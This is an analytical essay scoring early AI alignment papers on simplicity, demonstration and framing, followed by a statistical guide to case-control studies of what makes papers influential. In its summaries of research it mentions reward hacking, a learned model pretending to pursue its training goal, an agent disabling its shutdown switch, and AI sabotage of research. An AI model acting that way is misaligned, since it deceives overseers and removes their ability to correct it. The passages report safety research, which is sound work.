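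*Deep TAMER* scores 2 for demonstration, framing and simplicity. It earns the simplicity score because it adapts an existing method, TAMER, to deep networks using mostly standard parts. On these scales, it is at least as strong a candidate as the RLHF paper, yet chatbot developers adopted the RLHF paper's method of having people compare outputs rather than *Deep TAMER*'s method of having people score behavior live.

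The scale may be too coarse to capture the difference. Warnell and colleagues concentrated on one game, while Christiano and colleagues used eight robotics tasks and seven games and added new behaviours such as the backflip. A finer scale, fixed in advance, could count tasks.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) studies how an agent could learn without making a catastrophic mistake. A person watches the agent and blocks any catastrophic action. A classifier learns to imitate the person's decisions and takes over after 4.5 hours. The researchers called the scheme "simple", and its only clearly new part is using a trained classifier to block actions, so the paper scores 2.

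Saunders and colleagues tested their method of blocking catastrophic actions on three Atari games, after deciding which outcomes would count as catastrophes. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused none. In Road Runner, deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001. A Pong agent that was penalized for catastrophes but not blocked kept causing them because it periodically forgot how bad they were. The researchers also calculated that other Atari games would need years of human time.

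The paper scores 2 for demonstration because real people blocked actions in widely used games, though a strict scorer might give it 1 because the catastrophes were invented. It scores 2 for framing because its examples include self-driving cars and Microsoft's offensive chatbot Tay. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) still cites it, but the scheme never became a standard way to train AI systems.

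Saunders and colleagues reported that their implementation would not scale to larger tasks, while Christiano and colleagues reported that the human feedback for RLHF was already about as cheap as computing time. They estimated $36 of labour and $25 of computing for an Atari game. Scoring papers only on whether they have a demonstration misses this difference in results.

### Reward design and side effects

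*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed the idea of treating the reward a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants, which *Concrete Problems* had also suggested. In its main example, a designer trains a robot to reach a target across grass and dirt. The training area has no lava, so the reward doesn't cover it, and a robot that takes the reward literally will later drive through lava.

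The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in training)

The constant β is higher for a more reliable designer. Because the training area had no lava, a true reward that penalizes lava fits the evidence as well as one that doesn't. The robot can't rule out a large penalty for lava, so it goes around it if it plans cautiously.

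*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) scores 2 for framing. It scores 1 for demonstration because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the lava world themselves and simulated the designer. It also scores 1 for simplicity because the method needs both a new model of the designer and a new approximation to make the calculation feasible. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the method as a way to reduce reward hacking, so researchers were still reading the paper four years later.

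Three other papers studied side effects partly or entirely in gridworlds, which are small grids where an agent moves one square at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) released eight test environments, each for a different safety problem. Each environment has a reward the agent sees and a hidden score that measures how well the agent does what the designers want.

In the side effects environment, a box blocks the shortest route to the goal. The agent receives 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one per step. If it pushes the box into a corner, it reaches the goal in five steps for a visible reward of 45, but a hidden penalty of 10 lowers its true score to 35. A seven-step route that leaves the box movable earns a visible reward and a true score of 43. Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, which learned to earn the visible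 reward but did poorly on the hidden scores in problems like this.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" scores 2 for simplicity because its central new idea is a performance measure hidden from the agent. It scores 1 for demonstration because it shows the predicted failures in toy settings. It also scores 1 for framing because Leike and colleagues chose the problems with very powerful agents in mind and wrote that these problems might matter less before such agents exist.

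The paper nevertheless has some of the clearest recent use in the set, as a source of tests for language model agents, which barely existed in 2017. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) evaluates agents on five of the paper's environments without telling them what is dangerous, and adds text versions set in office tasks such as moving a database. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* gives language models text versions of the grids without describing the goals or rewards.

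Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it closes off future options. For each possible state of the world, the method compares how easily the agent can reach it now with how easily it could have done so from a baseline, such as the state if it had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss:

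penalty = average over states of max(reachability from baseline − reachability now, 0)

A simpler penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Averaging reachability over all states avoids this problem. In the box environment, pushing the box into a corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it sideways, so it receives a larger penalty.

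The paper scores 2 for framing and 1 for demonstration. It also scores 2 for simplicity, because scorers use the first public version, which introduced one new part, the reachability measure. The revision added a new variant of the baseline and a way to account for delayed effects, which would lower the simplicity score to 1.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, built on this idea. Their agent has a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue. Before each action, it compares how well it could still achieve each one after acting with how well it could after doing nothing:

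adjusted reward = reward − λ × (total change in the extra goals) / (total value of the extra goals if it does nothing)

The constant λ controls how cautious the agent is. For example, if two extra goals would be worth 10 and 8 when the agent does nothing, and an action lowers the first to 4, the total change is 6 out of 18. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is about 0.22. In the paper's gridworlds, reaching the main goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, which reduced the value of every extra goal to zero. The penalty for finishing was therefore λ, which left an adjusted reward of 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

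Turner and colleagues chose the extra goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. This suggests that very different goals often depend on keeping the same options open. The version that learned without a model of its environment failed a test of whether it would accept being shut down, because it compared only one step ahead and missed the delayed effect of disabling the switch.

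The paper scores 2 for framing and 1 for demonstration. It also scores 1 for simplicity because its extra goals and its step-by-step comparison with doing nothing were both new. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds directly on it by replacing the extra goals' values with other scores and adjusting λ during use to limit how often bad outcomes occur.

Turner and colleagues showed that relative reachability, the method Krakovna and colleagues had proposed earlier, is a special case of their own method. Some of the earlier paper's influence may therefore appear only in citations of the later one. The earlier paper scores higher on simplicity, so counting only direct recent use would make simplicity look like a slight disadvantage here.

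### Influential papers with little or no experimental support

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four co-authors argued that training can produce a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning it searches for ways to achieve some goal. That goal may differ from the one it was trained on. The model could still perform well in training, either because the two goals happen to agree there or because it is pretending to pursue the training goal. It could then behave differently in use.

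"Risks from Learned Optimization" has no experiments, so it scores 0 for demonstration. It scores 1 for framing because it describes the problem in terms of ordinary training but focuses mainly on advanced systems. It introduces several new terms, but the central claim needs only about two, "mesa-optimizer" for the learned optimizer and "mesa-objective" for its goal. It therefore scores 1 for simplicity, although someone who considers the vocabulary a new formalism would give it 0.

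Alignment researchers still use terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), including "inner alignment" for the problem of making the learned goal match the intended one. *MISR* (2024), a study of whether leading models reason about themselves in pursuit of a goal, cites the paper alongside Hubinger's later experiments on deceptive language models. Those experiments came five years after the paper, so they can't explain its early influence.

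*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addressed tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer in short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend.

"AI Safety via Debate" supports its case for debate with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time, working alone, can check answers to problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions have short proofs. If both sides debate perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger.

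"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which two agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The proposal depends on human judges recognizing the better argument, but the experiment used a classifier in their place, so the paper scores 1 for demonstration. It scores 2 for simplicity. It also scores 2 for framing because people already struggle to judge some tasks directly, though the method was meant to keep working as systems improved.

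Researchers kept developing the idea of debate even though its experiment was limited. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) fixed a weakness in the theory, which had assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) continues the theoretical work.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) outlined how debate could support an argument that an AI system doing research inside a company won't sabotage it. The argument holds only if the system becomes good at debate, being good at debate implies honesty, the system stays honest during use, and the setting tolerates some errors. They also listed open problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument was convincing. Seven years after debate was proposed,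 it was still influential mainly as a research programme.

### The scores side by side

| Paper | Simplicity | Demonstration | Framing | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems* | 2 | 0 | 2 | Common map of safety problems, cited in 2026 |
| Russell and colleagues, *Research Priorities* | 2 | 0 | 2 | Basis of an open letter, discussed in a 2020 agenda |
| Taylor and colleagues, MIRI agenda | 2 | 0 | 1 | Cited beside *Concrete Problems* in 2017 and 2018 |
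| Christiano and colleagues, RLHF | 1 | 2 | 2 | Basis of chatbot training |
| Warnell and colleagues, *Deep TAMER* | 2 | 2 | 2 | Not the approach chatbot developers chose |
| Saunders and colleagues, *Trial without Error* | 2 | 2 | 2 | Cited in robotics in 2025 |
| Akrour and colleagues, *APRIL* | 1 | 1 | 2 | Forerunner of the RLHF paper |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *Inverse Reward Design* | 1 | 1 | 2 | Described in a 2021 survey |
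| Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability | 2 | 1 | 2 | Generalized by Turner and colleagues |
| Turner and colleagues, attainable utility | 1 | 1 | 2 | Extended in 2026 |
| Leike and colleagues, gridworlds | 2 | 1 | 1 | Test environments for language models in 2026 |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | 1 | 0 | 1 | Source of terms still in use |
| Irving and colleagues, debate | 2 | 1 | 2 | Theory and safety arguments in 2025 and 2026 |

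The less-used papers were simple too. *Deep TAMER* and *Trial without Error* both score higher on simplicity than the RLHF paper, or tie with it under the more generous count. If the RLHF paper is foundational and its score of 1 is right, a paper did not need the top score to succeed.

Learning from preferences may owe some of its reputation for simplicity to later summaries. For example, *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, introduces the framework with little more than the preference formula and the loss used to fit it.

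**Demonstration.** *Concrete Problems* and *Risks from Learned Optimization* both score 0, so they are possible counterexamples to the claim that a demonstration was necessary. A strong demonstration was also not enough to match RLHF's success, since *Deep TAMER* and *Trial without Error* each had one. The remaining evidence that demonstrations mattered is the contrast between the RLHF paper and *APRIL*. Demonstrations may also matter more for methods than for agendas or arguments, but the four papers on reward design and side effects all score 1, so they can't help settle this.

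**Mainstream framing.** Ten of the thirteen papers score 2, including most of the less-used ones. The gridworlds paper and *Risks from Learned Optimization* became influential with a score of 1, so if they count as foundational, the top score was not necessary. None of the thirteen scores 0, though "Vingean Reflection", a 2015 MIRI report on how an AI system could trust much smarter versions of itself, probably would. Without more papers like it, the set provides little evidence about whether relying entirely on superintelligence hurts a paper.

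Only *Deep TAMER* and *Trial without Error* have the top score on all three traits. Neither was a success on the scale of RLHF, so the three traits together are not enough to produce one. They may still be enough for foundational status, because either paper might rank in the top 10% for 2017 once the citations are counted.

The papers are also not independent. *Concrete Problems* suggested penalizing an agent's impact, treating the reward as uncertain, and training a model to predict rewards from limited feedback. Several other papers in the table developed these ideas and cited it. That is partly why it counts as influential, so comparing it with them is awkward.

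### A few papers chosen without regard to fame

RAFT's 50 labelled examples from the 2020 database were not meant to represent famous work. Four of the items labelled as safety research first appeared between 2016 and 2018, excluding blog posts and governance research. One is the relative reachability paper, and the other three can be scored roughly from their abstracts.

In 2016, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed an agent that treats its reward signal as evidence about what it should value, with a constraint that removes the incentive to tamper with the signal. Both parts seem to be new, so the proposal scores 1 for simplicity. It also scores 1 for framing, because the problem it addresses concerns "arbitrarily intelligent agents". The same year, Caspar Oesterheld suggested giving an AI system a backup goal in case its main one fails. This is a single idea, so it scores 2 for simplicity,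 but the argument for it relies on very powerful AI, and the abstract describes no experiment.

In 2018, Hélène Plisnier and colleagues modified a standard learning algorithm so that a person could override an agent before it did something undesirable. They reported that the agent learned much faster than with reward-based feedback and needed about a tenth as much advice. The paper scores 2 for simplicity, 2 for framing and at least 1 for demonstration. It resembles *Trial without Error* in its aim and scores, and it is much less well known than the RLHF paper.

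Three of these four papers score 2 for simplicity, two score 2 for framing, and two report experiments. If they were a random sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true share of simple papers would be about 19% to 99%.

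## Calculating how much a trait predicts, and how many papers that takes

To measure how much a trait changes a paper's chance of becoming foundational, an investigator needs a set of papers that nobody picked by hand. In a cohort study, the investigator scores every paper from a period for the trait and records which became foundational. In a case-control study, the investigator scores only the foundational papers and a random sample of the forgotten ones.

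Either design can use papers from 2016 to 2018. *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* (Bashir, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) calls a cohort "retrospective" when its records existed before anyone asked the research question. The traits in a paper's first version still come before its citations, because that version was complete before anyone could cite it.

The choice between the designs depends mostly on how long it takes to score each paper for the trait. A criterion such as the top 10% by citations requires a citation count for every paper, so the outcomes are known for the whole set in either design. Blind scoring by two people is much slower. If it takes four hours of work per paper, scoring 300 papers takes 1,200 hours and scoring 48 takes 192. Bashir and colleagues recommend sampling from within a cohort when information is easy to store but slow to analyse, such as handwritten medical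 notes that someone has to code. Scoring the full cohort is worthwhile if the trait is quick to score or rare.

### The odds ratio in a cohort

Suppose an investigator finds 300 papers, 12 of which became foundational. The trait appears in 9 of those 12 and in 144 of the other 288.

| | Foundational | Forgotten | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the trait | 9 | 144 | 9/153 = 5.9% |
| Lacks the trait | 3 | 144 | 3/147 = 2.0% |
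| All papers | 12 | 288 | 12/300 = 4.0% |

The odds of success are 9 to 144 for papers with the trait and 3 to 144 for papers without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.0. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5 (75% / 50%) because it compares the odds for papers with the trait to the odds for all papers.

An odds ratio of 3 sounds large, but it rests on 12 successes. A fair coin tossed 12 times comes up heads nine or more times in about 7% of trials. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval, calculated on the logarithm of the odds ratio. The standard error comes from the four counts in the table:

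standard error = √(1/9 + 1/144 + 1/3 + 1/144) ≈ 0.68

The 95% confidence interval for the log odds ratio is ln 3 ± 1.96 × 0.68, which converts to an odds ratio between about 0.8 and 11. Even a threefold difference in odds could therefore be chance, because the data are compatible both with a trait that slightly lowers the odds of success and with one that multiplies them by 11.

### The same papers in a case-control study

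Now suppose that the investigator scores all 12 foundational papers but only 36 of the forgotten ones, and that 18 of those 36 have the trait. The odds ratio is (9 × 18) / (18 × 3), which is still 3.0. The interval widens only a little, to between 0.7 and 13, although the investigator has scored 48 papers instead of 300. (A real sample would rarely match the full set this neatly. If 15 of the 36 had the trait, the odds ratio would be 4.2, and if 21 did, it would be 2.1.)

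Of the 27 sampled papers with the trait, 9 are foundational, or 33%, compared with 3 of the 21 without it, or 14%. Both figures are far too high as estimates of a paper's chance of becoming foundational, because the investigator kept every foundational paper and threw away seven out of eight of the others.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a simple correction. Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, models the log odds of success as an intercept plus a coefficient for each trait. Sampling by outcome distorts only the intercept, and the correction is:

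corrected intercept = fitted intercept − ln[((1 − t)/t) × (y/(1 − y))]

Here t is the true share of successes, 12/300 = 0.04 in the example, and y is their share in the sample, 12/48 = 0.25. The expression in square brackets is therefore 24 × 1/3 = 8. The fitted intercept is ln(3/18) ≈ −1.79. Subtracting ln 8 ≈ 2.08 gives −3.87, and adding the trait's coefficient, ln 3 ≈ 1.10, gives −2.77. Converting these log odds back into chances restores 2.0% without the trait and 5.9% with it.

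The correction needs the true share of successes, t, which is uncertain if the search missed papers. If it missed 100 forgotten papers, t would be 3% and the chance of success with the trait would be 4.4%. The software described in *Rare Events Logistic Regression for Dichotomous Dependent Variables with relogit* (Choirat, Gandrud and colleagues, 2017) accepts a lower and an upper limit for t and returns a range of estimates.

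Correcting the intercept cannot repair a badly chosen sample. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. Besides having cancer, the patients differ from the others in having sought medical care and received the right tests. *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research* gives a rule that prevents this: every control must be someone who would have counted as a case if they had developed the disease. Similarly, every forgotten alignment paper in the sample should be one that would have turned up in the same search and met the same criterion for being foundational if enough people had cited it.

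*Characterizing the highly cited articles* (Dorta-González and Santana-Jiménez, 2018) applied a case-control design to papers in general, comparing 4,956 papers from the most cited 1% of their field and year with 4,998 others. A colon appeared in the titles of 23% of the highly cited papers and 18% of the others. This gives an odds ratio of about 1.4, with an interval from roughly 1.2 to 1.5. With thousands of successes, a study can therefore establish a much smaller difference than the one that remained in doubt with 12. But the difference in a paper's chances is tiny. After King and Zeng's correction, about 1.3% of papers with a colon in the title reach the top 1%, compared with 0.9% of those without.

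### Why more forgotten papers help so little

The two counts of foundational papers, 9 and 3, contribute 97% of the squared standard error in the full cohort, so adding forgotten papers reduces only the other 3%. The table below keeps the 12 foundational papers and varies how many forgotten papers the investigator scores. In every case, half of the forgotten papers have the trait.

| Forgotten papers scored | Per foundational paper | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
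|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.5 to 17 |
| 36 | 3 | 0.7 to 13 |
| 48 | 4 | 0.7 to 12 |
| 120 | 10 | 0.8 to 12 |
| 288 | 24 | 0.8 to 11 |
| Unlimited | | 0.8 to 11 |

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved a general version of this for large data sets. When successes are rare, the precision of the estimates depends on the number of successes, not the total number of observations. A researcher can discard most of the failures and lose almost no precision, as long as the remaining failures still far outnumber the successes.

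King and Zeng advise collecting no more than about two to five failures for each success. Their data set had 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, only 1,042 of them at war, and they found that leaving out nearly 300,000 of the peaceful ones would barely change the conclusions. The gain from adding more failures per success shrinks quickly. According to *Application of the matched nested case-control design to the secondary analysis*, a study with five controls (failures) per case (success) is only 4% more efficient than one with four.

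There are two exceptions. The first is a trait that is rare among forgotten papers. If only 5% of them have it, a sample of 36 will contain about two that do, and most of the standard error will come from that small count. The second is a very strict significance threshold. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023), in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case*, considered genetic studies that test millions of variants and therefore require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. If such a study had a 20% chance of detecting an association using one control per case, it would have a 65% chance using four and 84% using fifty. At the ordinary 5% threshold, even a hundred controls per case would raise the same 20% only to 35%.

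### How many foundational papers a reliable answer needs

With 12 foundational papers and a trait that half of forgotten papers have, the confidence interval for the odds ratio excludes 1 only if at least 10 of the 12 have the trait. If the true odds ratio is 3, this happens about 39% of the time. Ten out of 12 gives an estimated odds ratio of 5, so every study of this size that reached significance would overstate the true ratio.

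A rough formula for the number of foundational papers needed is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [1/(p(1 − p)) + 1/(k × q(1 − q))] / (ln OR)²

Here OR is the true odds ratio, p and q are the trait's frequencies among foundational and forgotten papers, and k is the number of forgotten papers scored for each foundational one. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the association. The table assumes that half of forgotten papers have the trait.

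| True odds ratio | Foundational papers needed, k = 3 | Foundational papers needed, k = 24 | Total papers when k = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 263 | 207 | 5,175 |
| 2 | 96 | 77 | 1,925 |
| 3 | 44 | 36 | 900 |
| 5 | 26 | 23 | 575 |

About 40 foundational papers would therefore be enough to detect a threefold difference in odds, and a twofold difference would take 80 to 100. Rarer traits require more papers. *Pesticides and Parkinson's Disease* calculates that if only 10% of controls were exposed, a study needs nearly 400 cases and as many controls for a 90% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. Of the 38 case-control studies it reviewed, only three had more than 375 cases.

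Early alignment research may not contain enough successful papers to reliably detect a moderate effect. If the search for papers from 2016 to 2018 found 300, a top-10% criterion would make 30 of them foundational. A study of the full cohort would then have about a 71% chance of detecting a large effect (an odds ratio of 3) and about a 40% chance of detecting a moderate one (an odds ratio of 2). If the study found nothing, a moderate effect would remain quite possible.

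The investigator could include papers from more years or lower the cut-off, though a lower cut-off changes what "foundational" means. The investigator could also compare full citation counts, which contain more information than whether each paper passes the cut-off. This answers a different question, because a trait that helps a typical paper may do little to produce a great success. Under the model of risky firms, a trait can also make a great success more likely without helping the typical paper.

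Many researchers use a simpler rule, requiring at least ten events (here, foundational papers) for each variable in a logistic regression. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) cites recommendations of 10 to 20, and up to 50 when the analyst selects variables from a longer list. In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) found the evidence for such rules weak, because the accuracy of the estimates also depends on the total sample size and other factors. The rule also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. The invented cohort meets it, with 12 foundational papers and one trait, but can't distinguish an odds ratio of 3 from 1.

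In *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, Allison (2012) stresses that the number of events matters more than their rarity. He considers 20 events among 1,000 observations a problem but thinks 200 among 10,000 may be fine, although both are 2%. He replied that "sometimes you just have to give up" when a reader asked how to analyse two events among 214 people.

### Traits that every foundational paper has

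If all 12 foundational papers have the trait, calculating the odds ratio requires dividing by zero. Ordinary logistic regression then has no finite estimate of the trait's effect, a problem statisticians call separation, and some software prints a huge, meaningless number without a warning.

The usual remedy is a method by the statistician David Firth, which adds a penalty that pulls estimated chances towards one half. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, proved that the penalty always gives finite estimates in logistic regression. For a two-by-two table, it amounts to adding 0.5 to each count, as Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, explain. The odds ratio becomes:

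(12.5 × 144.5) / (144.5 × 0.5) = 25

The estimate is finite but still very uncertain. Williams (2018), in *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression*, recommends a profile likelihood interval in these cases, which tests each possible odds ratio against the data and doesn't assume that the uncertainty is symmetric. Here the interval runs from about 3 to more than 3,000, so the trait is clearly associated with success, but the data barely limit how strong the association could be.

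A single exception would change the estimate a lot. If the investigator found a thirteenth foundational paper that lacked the trait, the odds ratio under Firth's method would fall from 25 to 8.3. *Bring More Data!* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze, 2019) describes a real case from a study of parasites in birds. None of the 17 seed-eating birds in the first sample had parasites, but 2 of 30 did in the final sample, and the estimated effect became much smaller. In the paper's simulations, applying Firth's method to the original data was usually more efficient than collecting observations until an exception appeared.

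Small studies tend to exaggerate associations, and Firth's method also reduces this problem. In the main example, where 9 of the 12 have the trait, it lowers the odds ratio from 3.0 to 2.7. But it overstates the chance of rare events, giving 6.2% and 2.4% instead of 5.9% and 2.0%. Puhr and colleagues fix this by adjusting the intercept until the average predicted chance equals the observed share of successes.

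King and Zeng proposed one correction for sampling by outcome and another for small-sample bias. Williams cites simulations by Heinz Leitgöb in which the second overcorrected with fewer than 200 observations, so Firth's method is the safer choice for a case-control study of 48 papers.

### Testing several traits

An investigator who tests simplicity, demonstration and mainstream framing, each at the 5% level, has up to a 14% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95³) if none of the traits matters and the tests are independent. Trying two cut-offs for each trait and two definitions of success makes 12 tests, which would raise the figure to 46% if they were also independent. Those tests overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

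The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With three traits, each p-value must be below 1.7%. Detecting an odds ratio of 3 with three forgotten papers per foundational one would then take 58 foundational papers instead of 44. With 20 traits it would take 83.

Counting the significant results can also show whether there are more than chance would produce. Dorta-González and Santana-Jiménez compared title lengths separately in 107 research areas and found a difference at the 5% level in 19 of them. Chance alone would produce about five, so some of the differences are probably real, but the count doesn't show which ones.

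### Traits that work only in combination

A simple method might attract followers only if its authors also showed it working. Suppose that the investigator scores the same 300 papers for a second trait, with these results:

| | Foundational | Forgotten | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits | 8 | 72 | 10.0% |
| First trait only | 1 | 72 | 1.4% |
| Second trait only | 1 | 72 | 1.4% |
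| Neither | 2 | 72 | 2.7% |

Each trait has an odds ratio of 3 when tested separately, because 9 of the 12 foundational papers have it. An author who read only those two results might adopt one trait and expect to benefit, but in this example papers with just one trait do no better than papers with neither.

A direct test of whether two traits matter in combination compares the first trait's odds ratio among papers that have the second trait with its odds ratio among papers that lack it. These are 8 and 0.5, so the second trait multiplies the first trait's odds ratio by 16. The 95% interval for that multiplier runs from about 0.6 to 400, because three of the four groups contain only one or two foundational papers. Such tests generally need far more data than tests of a single trait. If each half of the papers gives an odds ratio with twice the variance of the whole set, the difference between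 the two has four times the variance. Detecting a threefold multiplier would therefore take roughly 175 foundational papers.

Treating the combination as a single trait is easier. Eight of the 12 foundational papers and 72 of the 288 forgotten ones have both traits, which gives an odds ratio of 6, with an interval from about 1.8 to 21. The interval excludes 1 even with only 12 foundational papers. But the result is convincing only if the investigator named the combination in advance. Three traits form three pairs and one trio, and someone who checks all four and reports the best one has run four tests.

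### The effect of scoring errors

Random scoring errors pull both the odds ratio and the likelihood ratio towards 1, which raises the number of papers needed. If scorers misjudge one in ten of the papers that have the trait and one in ten of those that don't, they record the trait in 70% of foundational papers instead of 75%, the odds ratio drops from 3.0 to 2.3, and the study needs 67 foundational papers instead of 44. If they misjudge one in five, the odds ratio is 1.9 and the study needs 118.

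An investigator who knows the error rates can estimate the true frequency:

true frequency = (recorded frequency − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

Here the correction gives (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 75%. The rates could come from a subset that several people score carefully. Agreement between two scorers isn't enough to estimate them, because both may make the same mistake. The interval also stays wide after the correction, which can't recover the information lost to errors.

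With only 12 foundational papers, errors on individual papers matter as much as the average error rate. If scorers wrongly give the trait to one more foundational paper, the odds ratio rises from 3 to 5 and the interval no longer includes 1. If they wrongly deny it to one, the ratio falls to 2. The score for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* alone could change the result, because the paper gets 1 or 2 for simplicity depending on how the scorer counts its method of choosing clips. The investigator should therefore repeat the calculation with each borderline foundational paper scored the other way.

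### What to register in advance

Registering a study means posting a dated plan on a public site before collecting the data. For early alignment papers, the investigator already knows which ones became famous and may remember their traits, so registration offers less protection than it would for new papers. It still limits the freedom to choose among analyses after seeing the scores. Along with the criterion for success and the scoring rules, the plan should state:

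- **Design:** whether the study will score every paper or a sample, how many forgotten papers it will take for each foundational one, and how it will draw them at random.
- **Smallest effect of interest:** the odds ratio that the study aims to detect, and its chance of doing so with the foundational papers available.
- **Main tests:** which traits and combinations the study will test, with one cut-off for each, and how it will correct for the number of tests. Anything else is exploratory and needs checking on other papers.
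- **Calculation:** Firth's method with profile likelihood intervals, for example, and the value or range of t for correcting a case-control sample.
- **Stopping rule:** King and Zeng suggest starting with equal numbers of successes and failures, then adding failures until the interval is narrow enough. The plan should set the target width, because an investigator who stops as soon as the interval excludes 1 will produce too many false positives.
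- **Prior knowledge:** which papers the investigator has already read or scored, including any that suggested the hypothesis.
- **Inconclusive results:** what the investigator will report if the interval includes both 1 and the smallest effect of interest. An interval from 0.8 to 11 would be a reason to look for more foundational papers, and no evidence that the trait is useless.

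## Separating the traits from authors, laboratories, timing and luck

Even a study with many foundational papers and a narrow confidence interval would show only that a trait is correlated with success. An author deciding whether to spend three months building a demonstration wants to know whether it would make the paper more influential. Demonstrations might be common among foundational papers for another reason, such as the resources of the laboratories that published those papers.

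### Authors and laboratories

A well-funded laboratory can afford to build running systems, and researchers may read its papers whether or not they include such a system. If so, the laboratory is a confounder, because it affects both a paper's traits and its later influence. The table below uses invented data for 300 papers, 100 of them from well-funded laboratories, and shows how many became foundational.

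| | Has a demonstration | Lacks one |
|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced laboratories | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Everyone else | 1 of 50 (2%) | 3 of 150 (2%) |
| All papers | 9 of 130 (6.9%) | 5 of 170 (2.9%) |

Across all 300 papers, those with a demonstration are more than twice as likely to succeed, with an odds ratio of about 2.5. Within each kind of laboratory, a demonstration makes no difference. The overall difference arises because the well-resourced laboratories produced most of the demonstrations and most of the successes.

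The hand-picked comparison has this problem. Its best evidence that demonstrations matter was the contrast between the 2017 RLHF paper and *APRIL*, but the RLHF paper came from OpenAI and DeepMind, while *APRIL* came from a French academic group that few alignment researchers followed. *Deep TAMER*, which had a strong demonstration but less influence, came from the US Army Research Laboratory and its university partners.

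The effect of an author's standing on citations is hard to measure, because well-known researchers may also write better papers. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) addresses this by studying papers that were already in print when their author gained status by being appointed an investigator of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research. It pairs 3,636 papers by future appointees with papers by scientists who had won early-career prizes in the same fields. The papers in each pair appeared in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and nearly the same number of citations before the appointment. The institute's money couldn't have improved papers that already existed, so any later gap in citations should reflect the author's new status.

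The gap was small overall. Papers published two or more years before the appointment showed no clear gain. Those published in the year just before it received about 24 extra citations over the next ten years, compared with an average of 68 for the control papers. That would move a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st, which would not put a typical paper in the top 10% but could lift one that was already just below the cutoff.

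Azoulay and colleagues found that status had a larger effect for papers on new topics and for younger scientists, and about twice the effect for papers in less prestigious journals. They think readers rely more on an author's reputation when the quality of the work is hard to judge. Early alignment papers were often preprints on a new subject, so reputation may have mattered more for them. The difference in status between OpenAI and an unknown student was also much greater than the difference between two prize-winning biologists.

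Comparing only the authors can overstate the effect of status. Azoulay and colleagues compared papers that appointees wrote after their appointment with papers by other scientists, matched mainly on the scientists' earlier records. The appointees' papers received about 10 more citations, or 12%. When the researchers required both papers in a pair to come from the same journal, the gap shrank by more than a third.

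### Matching papers and comparing an author's own work

A study of alignment papers could use the same kind of matching, but with different variables. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, matched retracted papers with others from the same year, journal or conference, and field that had received the same number of citations by the year of the retraction. They found matches for 5,256 of 6,188 retracted papers, with a median of 27 matches each. Matching on earlier citations makes sense for retractions because they happen after publication. A demonstration is part of a paper from publication, so it may have caused some of the early citations. Matching on those citations would remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

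It is safer to match on things settled before the paper appeared, such as its year, field and laboratory, and how often other researchers had cited its authors' previous work. Matching on venue is less safe, because reviewers may have accepted the paper for its traits.

If each foundational paper has one matched forgotten paper, the odds ratio comes only from the pairs that differ on the trait:

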